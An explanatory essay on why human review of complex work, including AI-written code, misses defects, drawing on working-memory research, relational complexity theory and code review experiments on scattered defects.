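# How human review fails as work grows more complex, and what that means for overseeing AI

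## What a reviewer has to do, and the limits of working memory

Review means checking work that somebody else produced. Editors review manuscripts, mathematicians review proofs, programmers review one another's code, and people now review the output of artificial intelligence (AI) too. Developers train AI systems partly on people's ratings of the systems' answers, and users approve or reject the actions the systems propose. Researchers also ask experts to grade AI output. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged AI-written reviews of journal papers. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats error detection as one way such oversight can reduce harm.

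All this assumes that a careful reader will notice what is wrong. Meanwhile, the amount to read is growing. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company that had told its developers to double their output with AI. The share of code changes that got at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that got an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Even when people do review work with many interdependent parts, how much they notice depends partly on a well-studied limit of human memory.

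### A defect in two places

Suppose a programmer wants users of a text editor to be able to reorder the columns in its file panel by dragging them. One file of the program defines a function, `columnMoved(from, to)`, which moves a column from position `from` to position `to`. A line in another file runs this function whenever a user drags a column, but it supplies the two values, called arguments, in the wrong order, with the new position first and the old one second. When a user drags the second column to fifth place, the function tries to move the fifth column to second place.

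Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, showed this defect to 50 programmers, most of them professionals, as part of a small change to a real editor. (A change is the set of edits that a reviewer looks at together.) The definition names its two arguments in a sensible order, and the call looks correct on its own. The compiler, the program that translates the code for the machine, accepts the call because both arguments are whole numbers. A reviewer can see the error only by comparing the call with the definition. Baum and colleagues call this a delocalized defect, meaning one that a reader can find, or find easily, only by combining information from separate places. The same change also had two local defects, off-by-one errors in range checks, which a reader could find by looking only at the function itself.

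Swapped arguments are rare, but they turn up in professional code and can do damage. At Google, one function looked up a user from a company's identifier and a user's identifier, in that order. A call elsewhere passed them the other way round, and the program reported that the user did not exist. Rice, Aftandilian and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Argument Selection Defects*, found 84 wrong arguments in the history of Google's code, 79 of which involved two or more arguments in the wrong order. Half of the 84 lasted four days or less. One stayed in the code for 792 days, and when somebody reported it, the team gave it the highest priority and fixed it within an hour. The count excludes errors that nobody noticed, because the researchers searched for corrections that programmers had described in words.

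The dragged columns also help to separate two things that the word "complexity" tends to run together. Size is how much there is to read. Interdependence is how much a reader has to consider together in order to judge any one part. The change in the experiment showed reviewers only 31 lines, so size was hardly the difficulty. A price list of a thousand lines is far bigger, yet a clerk can check it against the invoices one line at a time and forget each line before going on to the next. Halford, Wilson and Phillips, in *Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity*, give the example of counting peas in a box, which takes many steps and very little thought at any of them. They contrast it with a puzzle that the psychologist John Sweller had analysed. If five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow? The puzzle is a line long and most people find it maddening.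 (The answer is Wednesday.)

Size and interdependence usually rise together in practice, so Baum and colleagues did not try to treat them separately. But their two larger changes show that this is not always the case. One presented reviewers with 490 lines, many of them code that had simply moved, while the other presented 233 lines with more intricate logic. An experiment that finds reviewers do worse on larger changes may therefore not show whether they struggled because they had more to read or because they had more information to combine.

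### Seven items, or four

Working memory is the short-term store in which a person holds and combines information while thinking. A reader uses it to connect a pronoun with a noun from earlier in the sentence. Its capacity is small. *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) put the span of immediate memory at about seven items for many kinds of material. In the experiments it reviewed, people could repeat back about nine binary digits (zeros and ones), eight decimal digits, or five short English words drawn at random. The psychologist George Miller suspected that the recurrence of seven across largely unrelated experiments was "a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence". His more important finding was that an item could be almost any size.

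Nelson Cowan, another psychologist, gives an example in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001). Most people who read the letters *fbicbsibmirs* once and look away can't write all twelve down in order if they try to remember each letter separately. The task is much easier for anyone who recognizes four American abbreviations, FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS. Each abbreviation is a chunk, a group of items that a person has learned to treat as one, so it takes up only one place in working memory. A reader who has never heard of the IRS, the American tax office, gets less help.

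Practice can make chunks much larger. Sidney Smith, whose experiment Miller reports, drilled himself in translating groups of binary digits into single numbers (101 becomes 5, 000 becomes 0) until he could repeat about forty binary digits in a row. Other people studied the same codes for five or ten minutes and gained much less. Miller argued that the translation has to be almost automatic, or the person loses part of the next group while translating the last one.

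Cowan mainly argued that seven is too high. In an ordinary memory test, people rehearse and group the items as they go, so the score reflects both storage and these aids. Experimenters can block the aids, for instance by showing more items than people have time to rehearse or by making them keep repeating one word. People then remember about four chunks on average, with a range of three to five. Twenty-five years later, Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan (2026), in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, still put the limit at three or four for simple visual items.

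The four-item limit applies to what somebody can bring together in one comparison, so a reviewer won't necessarily fail when a change involves five things. Cowan left out experiments in which the display stayed visible during recall, because people could look again and refill their working memory. A reviewer can nearly always look again, since the definition of `columnMoved` is still on the screen or a short scroll away. Much of the difficulty may come before the comparison, in realizing that these two lines need comparing at all.

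The four-chunk estimate is also a measure of storage, and Halford and colleagues distinguish storing information for later from using it in a decision. When adding 79 and 86 mentally, for example, a person stores a partial result while working on the rest of the sum. Measuring how many variables people can reason about in a single step requires separate experiments.

The errors people make as working memory fills up somewhat resemble the defect in the file panel. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, gave people lists of words and then tested them on one word chosen at random. People made more errors with longer lists, and in most of these they gave another word from the same list, hardly ever one from outside it. They had kept the words but lost track of which belonged where. A programmer comparing a long call with its definition could plausibly make the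 same kind of error, remembering every name but mixing up the order, though Oberauer tested word lists and not code.

### Why the same page is harder for some readers

Cognitive load is the demand that a task puts on a particular person's working memory. It depends on the person because knowledge changes how many items there are to hold. Sweller, who developed a theory of cognitive load to explain why some material is hard to learn, measures complexity by "element interactivity", the number of pieces a learner has to keep in mind together because they make sense only in relation to one another. Memorizing chemical symbols is hard work but low in interactivity, since a student can learn Na for sodium without thinking about chlorine. Solving 3x = 9 is a much shorter task, but a beginner has to see how every symbol in three lines of working relates to the others, which the theory counts as fifteen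 interacting elements. Someone who knows algebra sees the equation as one familiar object.

Code behaves in much the same way. *Out of Sight, Out of Place* (2020) reproduces a line from the editor xvile, `kill(SIGKILL, cpid)`, which is meant to stop a running process. The arguments are backwards, because `kill` expects the process number first and the signal second. The defect is practically local for a reviewer who knows `kill` by heart and can see the mistake at a glance, but delocalized for anyone who has to find the definition. This difference can't be measured from the text alone. People who review AI-written code may well start at a disadvantage, because programmers build up chunks by writing a program, and these reviewers didn't write the one they are reading.

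### Scoring a reviewer

Measuring how well someone reviews requires at least two numbers. The detection rate, which research on code review calls effectiveness, is the share of the defects present that the reviewer finds. A false alarm is a report of a defect that doesn't exist. Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 changes, 20 of which contain a defect. A careful reviewer rejects 15 of the defective changes and mistakenly rejects 49 of the 980 sound ones. A second person approves everything without reading it, and a third rejects everything.

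| Reviewer | Detection rate | False alarms | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 75% (15 of 20) | 49 | 94.6% |
| Approves everything | 0% (0 of 20) | 0 | 98% |
| Rejects everything | 100% (20 of 20) | 980 | 2% |

The person who never read a line gets a larger share of verdicts right than the careful reviewer. Google warns developers that accuracy can mislead in the same way for automatic classifiers. If only 1% of cases are positive, a program that always answers "no" is 99% accurate but useless.

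High approval rates in real use are hard to interpret, because good and bad reviewers can approve the same share of requests. Users of Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, approve 97% of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The company was arguing for leaving most of these decisions to software, and it suggests that manual review can become a habit. It also grants that most of the requests are probably safe. If 3% of the requests were dangerous, reviewers who refused only those would approve 97%, and so would reviewers who refused 3% at random.

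The detection rate alone can also mislead. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, make this point about people who watch for rare signals. They use signal detection theory, which separates sensitivity, or how well the observer can tell a signal from its absence, from the criterion, or how much evidence the observer wants before reporting one. Sensitivity is usually calculated as d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the detection rate, F is the share of sound items that the reviewer wrongly rejects, and z converts a share into a distance along the normal curve. For the careful reviewer, H is 75% and F is 5%, so d′ is about 2.3. If H then falls to 50% and F falls to 1%, d′ is still about 2.3, and the reviewer has only become more reluctant to object. If H falls to 50% but F stays at 5%, d′ drops to about 1.6, and the reviewer has become worse at telling good work from bad.

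*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies this framework to people who oversee AI. The framework works best for yes-or-no verdicts. A reviewer who reads a long document can object to anything in it, so there is no fixed number of error-free passages from which to calculate F. An experimenter may have to report the detection rate with a count of false alarms instead.

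### What "collapse" could mean

A prediction that human review will collapse as AI work grows more complex could mean that performance declines steadily, with reviewers catching a smaller share of defects as each part is added. It could also mean that performance changes little up to some level of complexity and then drops sharply. Or it could mean that performance falls to chance, where a reviewer rejects sound work as often as defective work and the verdicts carry no information. In the table, the person who approves everything and the person who rejects everything are both at chance in this sense, although one of them is right 98% of the time.

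Research on memory does not settle which of these to expect. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* describes a long dispute between two theories. On the "slots" theory, a person can store about four items precisely and has to guess about any others. On the "resource" theory, there is no maximum number, but each added item makes the memory of all of them less precise. Miller describes an older experiment whose results do look like a threshold. People saw random dots for a fifth of a second and said how many there were. They made no errors with up to five or six dots, but had to estimate when there were more. By Miller's reckoning, they could still tell apart 20 or 30 different quantities. Performance can therefore change abruptly at a limit and stay well above chance beyond it.

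A fixed limit on working memory can reduce performance gradually rather than suddenly. Someone who can hold exactly four items from a list, and is asked about one at random, will have the answer 80% of the time if the list has five items and 50% of the time if it has eight. But if a judgment needs all the items at once, holding four out of five may be no better than holding none. On this reasoning, performance should decline gradually as size increases, and any sudden drop should appear where the items are highly interdependent. This model is very simple, however, and a reviewer who rereads, takes notes or knows the material can work around the limit.

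The three meanings call for different responses. If detection declines gradually, a second reader helps: two people who each find 40% of the defects, independently of one another, together find 64%. If detection drops sharply past a threshold, it would make more sense to split the work into smaller pieces, provided that each piece can be judged separately. If reviewers are at chance, adding more of them adds only noise. Evidence about reviewers needs to be checked against all three possibilities, but many experiments can test only one or two. Comparing one small task with one large task can show that detection fell but not how, because two points fit both a gradual decline and a sudden drop. To show that people are at chance, an experimenter needs to measure their false alarms as well as their detections, or give them a forced choice between two answers, where guessing would score 50%.

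## How many interacting variables a person can reason about

In 2005 four Australian psychologists reported that experienced academics did no better than guessing on a task that only required reading a bar graph. The task was hard because of the number of factors the academics had to consider together. The researchers had chosen this task to test a theory of why some single steps of reasoning are much harder than others.

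### Counting the variables in a step

The theory dates from 1998, when Halford and colleagues proposed measuring the difficulty of a step by its relational complexity, the number of variables a person has to consider together to take it. A relation links a fixed number of things. "Bigger than" links two, a larger and a smaller. Addition links three, such as 3, 2 and their sum, 5, and any two of them determine the third. Formally, a relation is a set of ordered groups, so "bigger than" includes (cat, mouse) but not (mouse, cat). Each place in a group is a variable because different things can fill it, and the number of places is the relation's complexity.

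Their example is the choice of a restaurant. Suppose a man chooses based only on money, eating somewhere cheap when he has little and somewhere expensive when he has plenty. This relation has two variables, money and restaurant, and anyone can quickly check a particular choice against it. Now suppose he goes somewhere expensive only if he has plenty of money and it is his anniversary, and otherwise goes somewhere cheap. The relation now has three variables, and nobody can tell whether an anniversary will affect his choice without knowing how much money he has. If hunger can also lead him to eat somewhere expensive, again only when he has the money, the relation has four variables.

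| | Not hungry | Very hungry |
|---|---|---|
| Little money, ordinary evening | cheap | cheap |
| Little money, anniversary | cheap | cheap |
| Plenty of money, ordinary evening | cheap | expensive |
| Plenty of money, anniversary | expensive | expensive |

Hunger changes his choice in only one of the four rows. Someone who tests its effect only on an anniversary, or only when he is broke, will conclude that it makes no difference. Statisticians call this a three-way interaction, because three factors jointly determine the outcome. Halford and colleagues also count the outcome as a variable, which makes four.

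According to this theory, a task is as complex as its hardest step, assuming the person takes the easiest route. By that standard, the swapped arguments in `columnMoved` are a simple problem, because a reviewer can check one argument at a time and neither check involves more than two or three things.

Halford and colleagues estimated from earlier studies of memory and visual search that an adult can handle one relation between four variables at a time. They called this a soft limit because the studies gave a range of values. They had also asked 30 academics and graduate students, all used to interpreting statistical interactions, what was the most complex interaction they could interpret with confidence. Ten answered two-way, fourteen three-way and six four-way.

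Each extra variable may make a relation much harder to reason about because it multiplies the number of possible combinations. If every variable can take ten values, two separate relations, each between two variables, allow 200 combinations in total (2 × 10²), while a single relation between four variables allows 10,000 (10⁴). The resources needed to represent a relation grew in a similar way in the neural network models that Halford and colleagues used.

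### Ways round the limit

People understand plenty of things that have more than four variables, often by chunking several variables into one. Speed is a relation between three variables, since it equals distance divided by time, but a driver reads it off a dial as one number. That number can then be used in a new relation, so that acceleration links two speeds and a time, and force links an acceleration and a mass. A physics student can work up to force this way without ever handling more than four variables at once. But the relations inside a chunk are inaccessible while it is in use. To work out how speed changes over twice the distance in half the time, the driver has to go back to distance and time. Similarly, a reviewer who treats a familiar function as one unit can consider more of the rest of the change, but can't notice a defect inside the function.

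People can also consider the variables in sequence, which Halford and colleagues call segmentation. This works only if the parts together hold all the information in the whole, and they offer a way to test that. Take three facts: John played tennis at the school, John played soccer at the park, and Mark played soccer at the park. These involve three variables (person, game and place), but anyone can rebuild them from two shorter lists, one of who plays which game and one of where each game takes place. Now add that Mark also played soccer at the school. Soccer now has two places, so someone working from the lists would wrongly conclude that John played soccer at the school too. Nobody can now check the facts two variables at a time. Reviewing a program file by file carries the same risk, because each file can look right when the combination is wrong.

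Seeing how to split a problem can be harder than solving the parts. Sweller's puzzle about the day that falls five days after the day before yesterday is equivalent to the equation x + 5 − 2 − 1 = 6, if Sunday is 1 and Friday is 6. The equation is easy for anyone who learned the steps at school. Halford and colleagues discuss both in their reply to critics, *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective When Assessments Are Based on Actual Cognitive Processes*, and argue that the puzzle is hard because people have to grasp its whole structure before they can find any steps to take. A reviewer who opens an unfamiliar program may well be in the same position, with each check easy but no obvious way to tell which checks to make.

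A person who can't chunk a problem or split it up may fall back on a simpler version. Halford and colleagues compare this to running an experiment with three factors and then analysing them two at a time. Most of the conclusions will be right, but they will miss any effect that depends on all three factors. In the restaurant table, a person who forgets about hunger and considers only money and occasion gets seven of the eight cells right. The University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005) applies the idea to high-stress work such as coordinating firefighters. In it, Halford says that an overloaded worker may become unable to continue, but that it is more serious if the worker continues with the simplified task and makes the wrong decision. A reviewer who simplified in this way would still catch ordinary mistakes, but would mainly miss those that arise from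 a combination of factors. This is an extrapolation, since the people in these studies were not reviewing work.

### Five factors and a bar graph

Finding the limit requires problems that people can neither chunk nor split. *How many variables can humans process?* (Halford, Baker and colleagues, 2005) used graphs of statistical interactions, because the effect of each factor in an interaction depends on all the others. The participants were 30 academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science who had experience reading such data.

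Each problem paired a bar graph of invented data on an everyday topic with an incomplete description, and the participant had to choose the wording that matched the graph. One description began with people's preference for fresh cakes over frozen ones, then covered whether that preference was stronger or weaker for carrot cakes than for chocolate cakes. A difference between the two is a two-way interaction. A third factor could then change the size of that difference, a fourth could change the effect of the third, and so on.

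Every factor had two values, so a three-way interaction took eight bars to show and a four-way interaction took sixteen. The researchers compared a three-way problem with a pair of two-way problems, which together also took eight bars and about the same amount of text. They also compared a four-way problem with a pair of three-way problems. In these comparisons, the number of factors to combine increased while the amount to read stayed roughly constant. The code review experiment by Baum and colleagues had not separated the two.

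Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions. On five-way interactions, people did no better than chance. The researchers concluded that four variables are at the limit of what a person can process.

This "four" is not quite comparable to the four from 1998, because the older method counts the outcome as a variable, so a four-way interaction has five. The wording of the problems may explain the difference, since it encouraged people to treat a preference for fresh cakes as a single variable, which merges one of the factors with the outcome. By either count, adding only two factors to the three-way problems left people guessing.

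Of the results described so far, this is the closest to a collapse in the strict sense. Participants chose between given wordings, so the success rate from guessing is known. They were familiar with this kind of graph and could see it as they worked, but looking at it again evidently wasn't enough when there were five factors.

Participants knew when they were struggling. They rated their confidence after each problem, and the ratings fell as the problems became more complex. *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005) reports that after the harder ones they made remarks such as "I kept losing information" and "I just lost track". This is mildly reassuring, since a reviewer who feels lost can ask for help or refuse to approve. But someone trying to complete a sentence can tell when they don't have an answer. A reviewer who has found nothing wrong may feel much the same whether the work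 is sound or they never thought to make the crucial comparison.

### Why reviewers may do better

A reviewer may still do better than guess when a change has five interacting parts. The researchers picked problems that are hard to break into parts, whereas programmers try to write code that other people can understand piece by piece. For example, a program for choosing restaurants might begin with the line "if there is little money, pick somewhere cheap". A reviewer who has checked that line can ignore the half of the table where money is short. Some defects do depend on five conditions at once, but the experiment didn't measure how common they are.

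The participants also had no notes or tools, and handling part of a problem outside the head can make it much simpler. In a study described in the 1998 paper, Andrews and Halford gave young children rules for a tower of coloured blocks, such as "red above green" and "green above blue". Building the tower was fairly easy because a child could use one rule at a time, putting green on blue and then red on green. Predicting whether red or blue would end up higher was harder because the child had to combine both rules mentally. When the researchers controlled for the number of relations in a single decision, building was no longer significantly easier than predicting. A reviewer who draws up a table of cases, or runs the program on each combination in turn, simplifies the problem in much the same way as the children who built the tower.

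The participants knew how to read interactions, but the data were also new to them. The data described sales of imaginary cakes, so the participants could not have learned chunks for them beforehand. A programmer who has worked on the same editor for years has had time to learn chunks for it. Halford and colleagues regard it as a major function of expertise to supply chunks that keep the important features of a problem and leave out the rest.

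In 1995, Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch proposed a different account of expertise, arguing that skilled people can use long-term memory as an extension of working memory. An expert stores new information there as it comes in and keeps in mind only the cues needed to retrieve it. An expert reviewer could therefore have far more of a program ready for use than would fit in four chunks. But the skill takes long practice and applies to the material the person practised on, so it should help least when the code is new to the reviewer. Under either account a limit remains, because the expert still has to combine whatever comes to mind, and practice with one program doesn't guarantee good chunks for another.

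### Disputes about the theory

In a damaging comment published with the 1998 paper, the psychologist Juan Pascual-Leone objected that the theory had no explicit rules for when people chunk or segment to get round the limit. He said this left "theoretical loopholes for explaining away empirical anomalies". If somebody solved a problem that should have been too complex, a defender could always answer that the person must have chunked it.

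In their reply, Halford and colleagues pointed to the test of splitting facts and recombining them, and to tasks, including a balance scale, for which they had predicted effects of complexity before anyone observed them. But they insisted that a researcher needs a clear, independently verified model of how people do a task before counting its variables. Psychologists have good models for problems like "Tom is taller than Mary". It would be much harder to build one for someone reviewing a 400-line change, who can start anywhere and look up anything. *Relational knowledge* (Halford, Wilson and Phillips, 2010) later cites a formal method for analysing complexity and keeps the limit at one relation between four variables. Even so, the theory is better at explaining why a defect was hard to see than at predicting, from the text of a change, that reviewers will fail.

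Two other commentators, Chalmers and McGonigle, doubted that people need to combine relations in their heads at all. Animals as different as pigeons and humans can learn over many trials to pick A rather than B, B rather than C, and so on down a series. When they first see B and D together, they tend to pick B. Simple associative learning explains the pigeons' choices without assuming that they grasp the order. Halford and colleagues agreed that people use the least demanding method that works, but replied that simple methods work only for some tasks. If you hear once that John is smarter than Stan and that Tom is smarter than John, you can put John in second place only by considering the two statements together.

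For review, the point they agreed on may matter more than the dispute. If people combine no more information than a task forces them to, a reviewer who doesn't have to compare two files will often not compare them, even with plenty of spare capacity.

John Anderson and his colleagues attribute the limit instead to a finite supply of activation, the mental resource that keeps information available. Halford and colleagues object that this gives no general way to compare the complexity of different tasks. For example, Anderson's group had measured complexity by the number of symbols in an equation, which doesn't work for problems without equations. The disagreement resembles the one between the "slots" and "resource" theories of memory, but because Halford and colleagues describe their own limit as soft, the two accounts are harder to tell apart in practice than in theory.

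Not everyone accepts the estimate of four. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* recounts Pascual-Leone's argument that Cowan's estimate left out the effort of activating procedures, as opposed to facts, and that counting both would bring the total closer to seven. Cowan answered that rehearsal and grouping could have inflated the higher figure. *Analogical reasoning and working memory*, a doctoral thesis from Durham University, found that working memory affected how well people reasoned by analogy, but that the effects of relational complexity were less evident than Halford's work had suggested. These disputes make the exact limit less certain, but there is still good reason to believe it is small.

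### Knowing a rule and not applying it

Reviewers can also fail at steps that are well within their capacity. In goal neglect, a person can correctly state a rule but doesn't follow it. *Goal neglect and knowledge chunking in the construction of novel behaviour* (Bhandari and Duncan, 2014) describes a 2008 experiment that used pairs of digits inside coloured shapes. People had to press a key on the side of the larger digit if the two shapes matched in colour or in form, but not in both. Otherwise they had to do nothing. The experimenters also taught one group to add up digits that had no shapes around them, but told them that no such digits would appear. Everyone then did the same task, but the group given the longer instructions was much more likely to neglect a rule, typically by pressing the key when the shapes matched in both colour and form.

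Bhandari and Duncan tested whether the total number of rules was to blame. They gave 32 people, aged 40 to 67, tasks made up of two unrelated halves. In one half, the screen showed vehicles. A minus sign meant looking at the left side and a plus sign meant looking at the right. The person had to find the motorbike on that side and touch the lower-case letter beneath it, unless a dot appeared under the letter, in which case they had to touch the dot. The dot appeared on a quarter of the trials. A simpler version showed just one motorbike on the screen, so people no longer needed the rules for finding it but still needed the rule about the dot. The other half worked the same way with books. Everyone had to repeat all the rules correctly before starting and had up to 20 seconds for each response.

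People made more errors on the rare trials when the same half of the task included the extra rules for choosing a picture. Extra rules in the other half made no detectable difference. People followed the picture rules about 98% of the time, so the rules can't have been very difficult in themselves. When the screen temporarily went back to a single picture, accuracy on the rare trials was 84.0%, compared with 81.4% with the full display, a difference that is not statistically reliable. The extra errors seem to have come from what people had learned about that half of the task, whether or not they needed it at the moment.

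Each person did eight of these halves, which gives 256 scores for the rare trials. Thirty of those scores were 50% or lower. Sometimes people ignored the dot, and sometimes they applied a rule from another part of the session, much as Oberauer's participants gave a word from the wrong place in the list. When asked afterwards, most could still state the rules, and faulty memory explained the errors in only nine of the 30 cases. Extra rules had the same effect in a second experiment with 48 people, even when the experimenters mixed the instructions for the two halves together. Forgetting explained a larger share of such failures in that experiment, 23 of 48.

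The finding suggests that a reviewer could know that arguments can be in the wrong order, say so if asked, and still miss a case of it. It also suggests that the number of things to watch for in one kind of check matters more than the number in the whole review. But the worst failures occurred mainly among people who scored below 100, the average, on a test of reasoning with unfamiliar problems. Those who scored above 100 seldom got fewer than half the trials right, and professional reviewers are probably more like them. The participants were also following arbitrary rules that they had just learned and could not look up, whereas a reviewer can consult a written list. When participants did neglect a rule, the neglect developed over the first few trials and then persisted. A reviewer who fails to apply a rule at the start may therefore keep failing to apply it, even if they remember it.

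## Code review experiments on size and scattered defects

The participants in those laboratory studies were not reviewing anything. Experiments on actual reviewers are rarer than the amount of research on code review would suggest. Davila and Nunes (2021), in *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review*, gathered 139 papers and found that researchers had mostly evaluated aids for reviewers without human subjects. Two experiments, one with students and the other with mostly professionals, gave programmers code with known defects and recorded which ones they found.

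### Defects that reach outside the page

In *Object-oriented inspection in the face of delocalisation*, Dunsmore, Roper and Wood (2000) asked what hard-to-find defects have in common. They were worried about object-oriented programming, which divides a program into classes, each combining data with the functions that act on it. The functions tend to be short and rely on one another, so the code for a single task may be spread across several classes. Reviewers had developed their methods for an older style of programming that kept more of each task's code in one place.

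The fullest account of the experiment is Dunsmore's doctoral thesis, *Investigating Effective Inspection of Object-Oriented Code* (2002). Third-year students at the University of Strathclyde had spent six weeks writing a library system in Java. Their lecturer then extended the system so that borrowers could reserve videos, and 41 students reviewed about 200 lines of the new code on paper. They worked alone under exam conditions for up to two hours, with a specification and a class diagram but no checklist. The researchers split the students into two groups and gave each group the same code with a largely different set of ten defects, so that they could study nearly twenty at once. Some defects were the lecturer's own mistakes, and the rest were planted.

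The students found an average of 6.3 defects out of ten in one group and 6.7 in the other, and took just under 80 minutes. Detection rates varied widely, from two defects that everybody found to two that nobody found. Nine of the twenty defects required information from outside the 200 lines, either from the rest of the library system or from the classes that come with Java. Dunsmore's detection rates for each defect average 51% for these nine and 76% for the other eleven. Eight defects were each missed by at least half of the students who could have found them, and six of those eight required outside information.

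One of the six was in a function called `purge`, which deletes reservations once their date has passed. It compares today's date with each reservation itself instead of with the reservation's date. The compiler allows this because Java's function for comparing dates accepts an object of any kind. To be sure that the line is wrong, a reader has to know that the comparison needs a date, that the list contains reservations, and that a reservation has a separate function that returns its date. None of this is in `purge`. Nine of the 18 students found the mistake.

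Students could easily have looked up any of those facts, but a student who assumed that the comparison worked had no reason to look. Dunsmore traces this idea to Soloway and colleagues, who studied how programmers understand a program. They argued that when related pieces of code are far apart, readers make inferences from what is nearby, and that these inferences are "quite error prone".

Some defects were easy to find even though they required outside information. Everybody in one group noticed one such defect, and 91% of the other group noticed another, because both clashed with the class diagram and with what students already knew about libraries. One of the hardest defects, a misplaced call to `purge`, lay entirely within the 200 lines, but only six of 18 students found it. The times at which students wrote down each defect suggest that they read from top to bottom, so they would have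 reached the call before they knew what `purge` did. Five of the six noticed the defect only much later.

The size of the gap also depends on how defects are classified. Dunsmore marked defects that required information from outside the code under review. Baum and colleagues also call a defect delocalized when all the places to compare are in front of the reader. By that definition, the misplaced call would probably count too, widening the gap to 49% against 80%. But the two defects that nobody found were the same mistake in both groups' copies (deleting items from a list while stepping through it), and leaving that mistake out narrows the original gap to 65% against 76%. The researchers described the experiment as exploratory, did no statistical test and did not count false alarms. The experiment is good evidence that scattered information was involved in most of the hardest defects, but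 at best a rough guide to how much difference it makes.

Professionals seem to have had the same trouble. Dunsmore surveyed 13 of them, asking which characteristics from a list described the defects that caused the most problems. Twelve chose defects whose evidence was spread across several classes, and none chose defects that a reader could identify from a single function.

### One small change and two large ones

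Baum and colleagues tested the effect of size, which the student experiment could not do because all the students reviewed the same amount of code. Their 50 programmers first reviewed the small change to the file panel, with its swapped arguments, and then two larger changes to the same editor in random order. Change A, the longer of the two, replaced an old way of running file operations with a new one. Change B, the more complex, extended the editor's search feature. A few of the defects were already in the code. The researchers planted the others, which ranged from misspelled messages to a fault that could make the program stall.

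The last two rows of the table separate delocalized defects from the rest. They are derived from the average numbers of defects the paper reports for each change.

| | Small change | Change A | Change B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines shown | 31 | 490 | 233 |
| Average review time | 8.5 minutes | 24 minutes | 27 minutes |
| All defects found | 59% of 3 | 35% of 9 | 35% of 10 |
| Delocalized defects found | 76% of 1 | 35% of 2 | 21% of 3 |
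| Other defects found | 50% of 2 | 35% of 7 | 41% of 7 |

The fall from 59% to 35% could simply mean that the researchers planted harder defects in the larger changes. For a fairer comparison, they put the same type of defect, a call with swapped arguments, once in the small change and twice in the large change A. In the small change, 38 of the 50 reviewers (76%) found the swap. Change A was the first large review for half of the reviewers, and nine of those 25 (36%) found the first of its two swaps. Ten of the 25 found the swap in the small change but missed this one, and none did the reverse. Slightly fewer (32%) found the second swap in change A.

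So people who had just found a swapped argument often missed one in a longer change. This is stronger evidence than the overall averages because it compares the same people on the same type of mistake.

The results for the two large changes are harder to interpret. Change A was twice as long as change B, yet reviewers found 35% of the defects in each. Baum and colleagues called the similarity astonishing, and wondered whether they had happened to pick two equally difficult changes or whether detection levels off beyond a certain size. If it levels off, detection doesn't collapse, at least not at these sizes. But B was more intricate, which may have offset A's greater length, and three changes are too few to show how detection varies with size. The researchers coded every remark reviewers made but reported no false-alarm rate, so the results also can't show how close any reviewer was to chance.

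### Are scattered defects harder to find?

The results in the table are mixed. In change B, reviewers found delocalized defects about half as often as other defects, while in change A there was no difference. In the small change, the delocalized defect (swapped arguments) was easier to find. Three quarters of reviewers caught it, but they caught the off-by-one errors, which were visible within a single function, only half the time.

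Detection of delocalized defects fell from 76% in the small change to 27% in the two large changes combined, while detection of other defects fell from 50% to 38%. Reviewers seem to have had little trouble combining two pieces of code when there was little else on the screen. In the small change, the definition of `columnMoved` and the faulty call appeared one directly below the other.

Counting the pairs of parts in a change gives a rough idea of why a larger change might hide such a defect. Baum and colleagues divided each change into parts, usually one for each altered function. The small change had 3 parts and 3 possible pairs, change A had 15 parts and 105 pairs, and change B had 21 parts and 210 pairs. The parts in most pairs are unrelated, and nobody would check every pair. But a reviewer has to pick out the few pairs that matter, which gets harder because the number of pairs grows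 much faster than the amount of code. A reviewer can come across a local defect by reading each part once, without comparing it with the others.

This explanation fits the numbers, but the experiment did not test it. The small change contained only one delocalized defect and two local ones, so an unusually easy swap or unusually awkward range checks could alone have produced the pattern. The delocalized defects in change B were also not swaps, and may have been hard to find for other reasons.

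### What memory scores predicted

If finding delocalized defects especially depends on working memory, people with more of it should be better at finding them. After the reviews, 45 of the programmers took a memory test in which they saw three to seven letters one at a time, solved arithmetic problems between them, and then had to recall the letters in order. The maximum score was 50. Baum and colleagues compared the scores with the number of defects each person found across all three reviews.

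The correlation between reviewers' memory scores and the number of defects they found was 0.24 for delocalized defects and −0.01, practically zero, for the other defects. These are values of Kendall's coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1. It is the share of all possible pairs of reviewers in which the one with the higher memory score also found more defects, minus the share in which that reviewer found fewer, with an adjustment for ties. If there were no ties, a coefficient of 0.24 would mean that the reviewer with the better memory found more delocalized defects in 62% of pairs and fewer in 38%. Choosing between two reviewers by their memory scores would therefore be better than choosing at random, but would still often be wrong.

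A correlation of 0.24 would arise by chance in about 2% of samples this size if memory and detection were unrelated. The researchers did not test whether this correlation differs reliably from the one for other defects. From a plot of the results, a high memory score seemed to them necessary for finding many delocalized defects but not sufficient, since some people with excellent scores found hardly any.

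Review time mattered more, with a correlation of 0.44 with the number of delocalized defects found. Baum and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that combined memory, time, how often people reviewed code in their work, and whether they took part at a company or online. In this model, scoring ten points higher on the memory test was associated with finding 0.87 more of the six delocalized defects, and reviewing for forty more minutes was associated with about the same gain. Forty minutes is a large increase, since the three reviews took an average of about an hour in total, but reviewers have more control over their time than over their memory.

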